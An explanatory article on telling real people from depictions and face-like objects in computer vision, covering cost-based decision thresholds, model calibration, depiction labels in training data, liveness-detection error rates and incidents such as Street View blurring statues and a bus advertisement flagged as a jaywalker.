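In CIDOC CRM, a standard model for museum records, an object depicts something if its form or optical qualities intentionally show that thing. By that definition, a totem pole can depict a bear, but an outlet does not depict a face. A search for depicted faces should return masks, carvings and smileys. Some wrong results are acceptable because a curator can skip them quickly.

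A privacy filter has a different aim but can tolerate similar mistakes. In 2008, Google began blurring faces in Street View, its collection of street-level panoramas. *Large-scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View* (2009) explains that the best face detectors of the time missed too many faces for this job. Google's engineers therefore set a sliding-window detector to find as many faces as possible. This produced many false positives, so they added a fast second stage to remove some of them.

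Google Street View's face-blurring filter sometimes blurs statues and animals. The artist Marion Balac collected screenshots of blurred religious statues and monuments in a series called "Anonymous Gods", which Gizmodo's *The Faceless Gods Of Google Street View* describes. It's Nice That's *The faces of monuments and statues blurred-out by Google Street View* mentions the Sphinx in Las Vegas and giant golden Buddhas. In 2016 Street View users found a cow with a blurred face near Cambridge, and Google admitted that its filter may have been "a little overzealous", according to Quartz's *Google Street View blurred the face of a cow*. These examples don't show how often the filter makes such mistakes, but each one does little harm compared with missing a real face, which exposes someone who never agreed to be photographed.

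A door lock and a pedestrian detector must both determine whether a living person is present. Recognising a face correctly is not enough, since a poster can show an accurate picture of a human face.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

We can use these differences to set a threshold. Let p be the probability that a person is present, F the harm from a false positive and M the harm from a miss. Correct decisions cause no harm.

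If the program reports a person, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average cost is (1 − p)F. If it reports nobody, the average cost is pM. Reporting a person is cheaper when

(1 − p)F < pM

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the program should report a person when

p > F / (F + M)

Here are two examples with invented costs:

| Program | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
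|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy filter | 1 (blurs a statue) | 50 (leaves a stranger's face visible) | 1/51, about 0.02 |
| Door lock | 50 (opens for a picture) | 1 (a resident has to try again) | 50/51, about 0.98 |

The privacy filter and the lock should act differently even if both give a carved figure a 10% probability of being a person. For the filter, blurring the figure has an average penalty of 0.9 and leaving it visible has an average penalty of 5, so it should blur. For the lock, opening has an average penalty of 45 and staying shut has an average penalty of 0.1, so it should stay shut.

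The threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalties for the two errors. If the penalty is 20 for braking needlessly and 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian, the threshold is again about 0.02. But a car that braked for everything with a 2% chance of being a person could be braking constantly, since up to 98% of the alarms near that threshold would be false. Raising the threshold would put pedestrians at risk, so the car needs better evidence, such as several views of the same object as the car approaches.

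### When the probabilities are wrong

The formula works only if p is accurate. For example, about 98% of the pictures that a detector scores at 0.98 should contain a person. A developer can check this on ordinary photographs, but the result may not hold for carvings or posters. The ImageNet classifiers gave very high scores to some pictures unlike anything in their training data.

In Chen and colleagues' tests with the reference wording, Qwen2-VL called every real face and every patch of plain colour human. Its answer therefore can't help anyone tell which of the two is in front of the camera.

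LLaVA-1.5's answers are more informative. It called all of the real faces human, but also 59% of the face-like objects in the main comparison. If a camera photographs nine such objects for every real face, LLaVA-1.5 will answer "human" for the real face and about 5.3 of the objects, so the chance that a "human" answer is right is 1/6.3, or about 16%. If the camera instead photographs nine real faces for every object, the chance is 9/9.59, or about 94%. In both cases, the privacy filter should blur the image and the lock should stay shut. These percentages overstate how far the lock can rely on a "human" answer, because the model was choosing among kinds of face, and a photograph of a human face would also fit "a human face".

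The lock may open when it shouldn't if the model gives an unfamiliar object too high a score. The same error only makes a privacy filter blur something unnecessarily, but the filter fails when a real person gets too low a score, perhaps because of face paint or an unusual angle. Out-of-distribution detection can catch some unfamiliar pictures, and a concrete "other" category gave CLIP a better alternative to "human", but neither makes the remaining scores accurate. When a program flags a picture as unfamiliar, the filter can blur it and the lock can stay shut, because those choices do less harm if they are wrong.

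### Marking depictions in the training data

If a detector gives a poster and a person the same score, no threshold can separate them, so the developer has to train the model to tell them apart. Open Images labels this difference in its "IsDepiction" field, where 1 means a depiction and 0 means the real thing. A developer building a pedestrian detector could use boxes marked 0 as examples of people and boxes marked 1 as examples to reject. For a museum search, the developer would keep the boxes marked 1 as correct answers. A program for both uses could have two outputs, one for what an image region shows and one for whether it is a depiction.

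Open Images has no usable value in this field for boxes made with a semi-automatic method called activemil, and uses −1 as a placeholder. A developer who treated −1 as "not a depiction" could train the model on cartoons as if they were people.

By the field's definition, a carving of a man should count as a depiction, just as a drawing does, because it is not a real man. An annotator working quickly might still label it differently, and a model trained mostly on flat drawings might learn to detect flatness and so mistake a statue for a person.

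The field also doesn't help with accidental faces. An annotator who sees an outlet has no reason to draw a "human face" box around it, so there is no box to mark as a depiction. Training has to include outlets as background, most usefully by retraining the model on its false detections, a method the early face detectors relied on.

### Recognising a subject in any medium

Research on recognising objects across photographs and artworks mostly serves museums. V7 Labs' *Photos and artwork images with object annotations* describes Photo-Art-50, a collection built to test this kind of recognition. It has 50 object classes with 90 to 138 pictures each, about half photographs and half artworks. To cover many styles, the collectors found the artworks with searches such as "horse cartoon", "horse painting" and "horse kid drawing". Because each class has both kinds of picture, a researcher can train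 a detector on the photographs and measure how much worse it does on the artworks.

Hamilton and colleagues summarise several studies of this problem. In one, Castrejon and colleagues trained networks on scenes in different media, and some units responded to the same concept in every medium. In another, Abbas and Chalup found that units in the middle of a network trained to detect human faces could also pick out the matching features of illusory faces. This suggests a detector may have the parts needed to detect a face in an object even if it classifies the object as not a face. But Abbas and Chalup used only ten pictures and judged the results by eye.

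Recognizing faces equally well in any medium can make a face-recognition lock less safe. A unit that responds equally to a photographed face and a painted one has discarded information about the medium, which the lock needs. Other parts of the network may still carry that information, such as brushstrokes or wood grain, and a separate output could learn to use it. A photograph on a poster is harder to detect because it has the skin texture of a real face.

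### Checking for a live face

Systems that identify people by their faces often check that a live person is in front of the camera, which engineers call presentation attack detection. *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines a presentation attack as presenting an artefact or human characteristics in a way intended to interfere with the system's policy. Active checks require the user to do something, while passive checks use only what the camera records.

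The standard's vocabulary can be confusing here, because the thing to detect is the attack. A false positive in the standard is a real user flagged as a fake. A fake accepted as a real user is a false negative, although in the cost formula it would be a false positive. Two error rates avoid the ambiguity, and VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a company's guide to the standard, explains both:

- APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of fakes that the check accepts as legitimate.
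- BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of legitimate users that it rejects as fakes.

Tuning a system to accept fewer fakes usually makes it reject more real users. Ngan, Grother and Hom evaluated passive, software-only checks in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)*, a 2023 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Paravision, a company that sells such checks, the report gives results at two settings. The convenience setting fixes the share of real users rejected (BPCER) at 1% and shows how many fakes get through. The security setting fixes the share of fakes accepted (APCER) at 1% and shows how many real users are rejected. The door lock in the example above would need the security setting.

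The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested six active and 12 passive systems, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported in March 2026. Eight of the passive systems met the department's minimum standard for how often they rejected real users (BPCER), but only one met its standard for how often they accepted fakes (APCER).

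The next table applies the lock's invented penalties, 50 for accepting a fake and 1 for rejecting a real user, to the published error rates of three systems. The last two columns compare a door that is rarely attacked, with 10,000 real users and 10 fakes, and a door under heavy attack, with 1,000 of each.

| System | BPCER | APCER | Cost at the quiet door | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
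| Paravision (passive) | Under 0.5% | 1.7% | Under 59 | Under 855 |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 4.8% | 3.3% | About 497 | About 1,698 |
| PAD-A 2 (active, anonymous) | About 6% | 0% | About 600 | About 60 |

PAD-A 2 narrowly failed the test because it rejected slightly more than 5% of real users. By this calculation, it is the worst of the three for a door that is rarely attacked but by far the best for one under attack. The calculation overstates the danger because it assumes that every accepted fake opens the door. A face lock also has to match the fake to an enrolled user, and a carved bear that passed the live-face check would probably fail that step.

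A 0% error rate also covers only the fakes the testers used. ISO/IEC warns against assuming that error rates measured on one set of fakes apply to another, because testers can't assemble a representative sample of everything somebody might present. In the standard's example, one system detects nine of ten kinds of fake every time and never detects the tenth, for an average of 90%, while another detects 85% of every kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get past it every time. According to Biometric Update, the testing laboratory BixeLab has similarly cautioned that people often compare results outside the conditions of the test.

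### A bus advertisement and a linesman's head

In November 2018 a camera system in the Chinese city of Ningbo identified Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree Electric, as a jaywalker. The system had captured her face from an advertisement on the side of a moving bus. Li reported in *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* that it showed her picture on a huge street screen used to shame offenders. The traffic police deleted the picture and promised a complete upgrade of the system. According to Tang (2018), they said they had already upgraded it.

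The software correctly matched the face in the advertisement to the woman it showed, but it wrongly treated any face at the crossing as a person crossing the road. A more accurate face detector would not have helped, and a higher threshold might not have either, because an advertising portrait is probably clearer than most pictures of pedestrians. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* questioned whether the system could detect live faces. A check for live faces might have caught the error, although the advertisement was not a presentation attack, since nobody put it there to mislead the camera. The system could also have looked for a walking body below the face.

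In October 2020, another camera made the opposite mistake when it took part of a real person for an object. Inverness Caledonian Thistle were streaming a home match against Ayr United with an unmanned Pixellot camera that was supposed to follow the ball. STV News' *Camera confuses linesman’s bald head for ball during match* (2020) reported that it intermittently followed the linesman's head instead. Viewers missed some of the action, including the build-up to Ayr's goal, according to Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*. One viewer complained of seeing the ball for only half the match, while the league described the problem as "a few brief instances".

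The Courier noted that the ball was light-coloured and that the sun was shining on the linesman's head. A detector that relied on a bright, round shape could easily confuse the two, but Pixellot's statement acknowledged the problem without giving a cause. If that was the reason, the detector accepted too wide a range of objects as balls, much as a face detector does with faces when it accepts two craters above sunlit ground. Training the detector on bald heads labelled as non-balls might fix this particular error. The program could also use movement, because a linesman's head stays near the touchline while the ball travels across the pitch.
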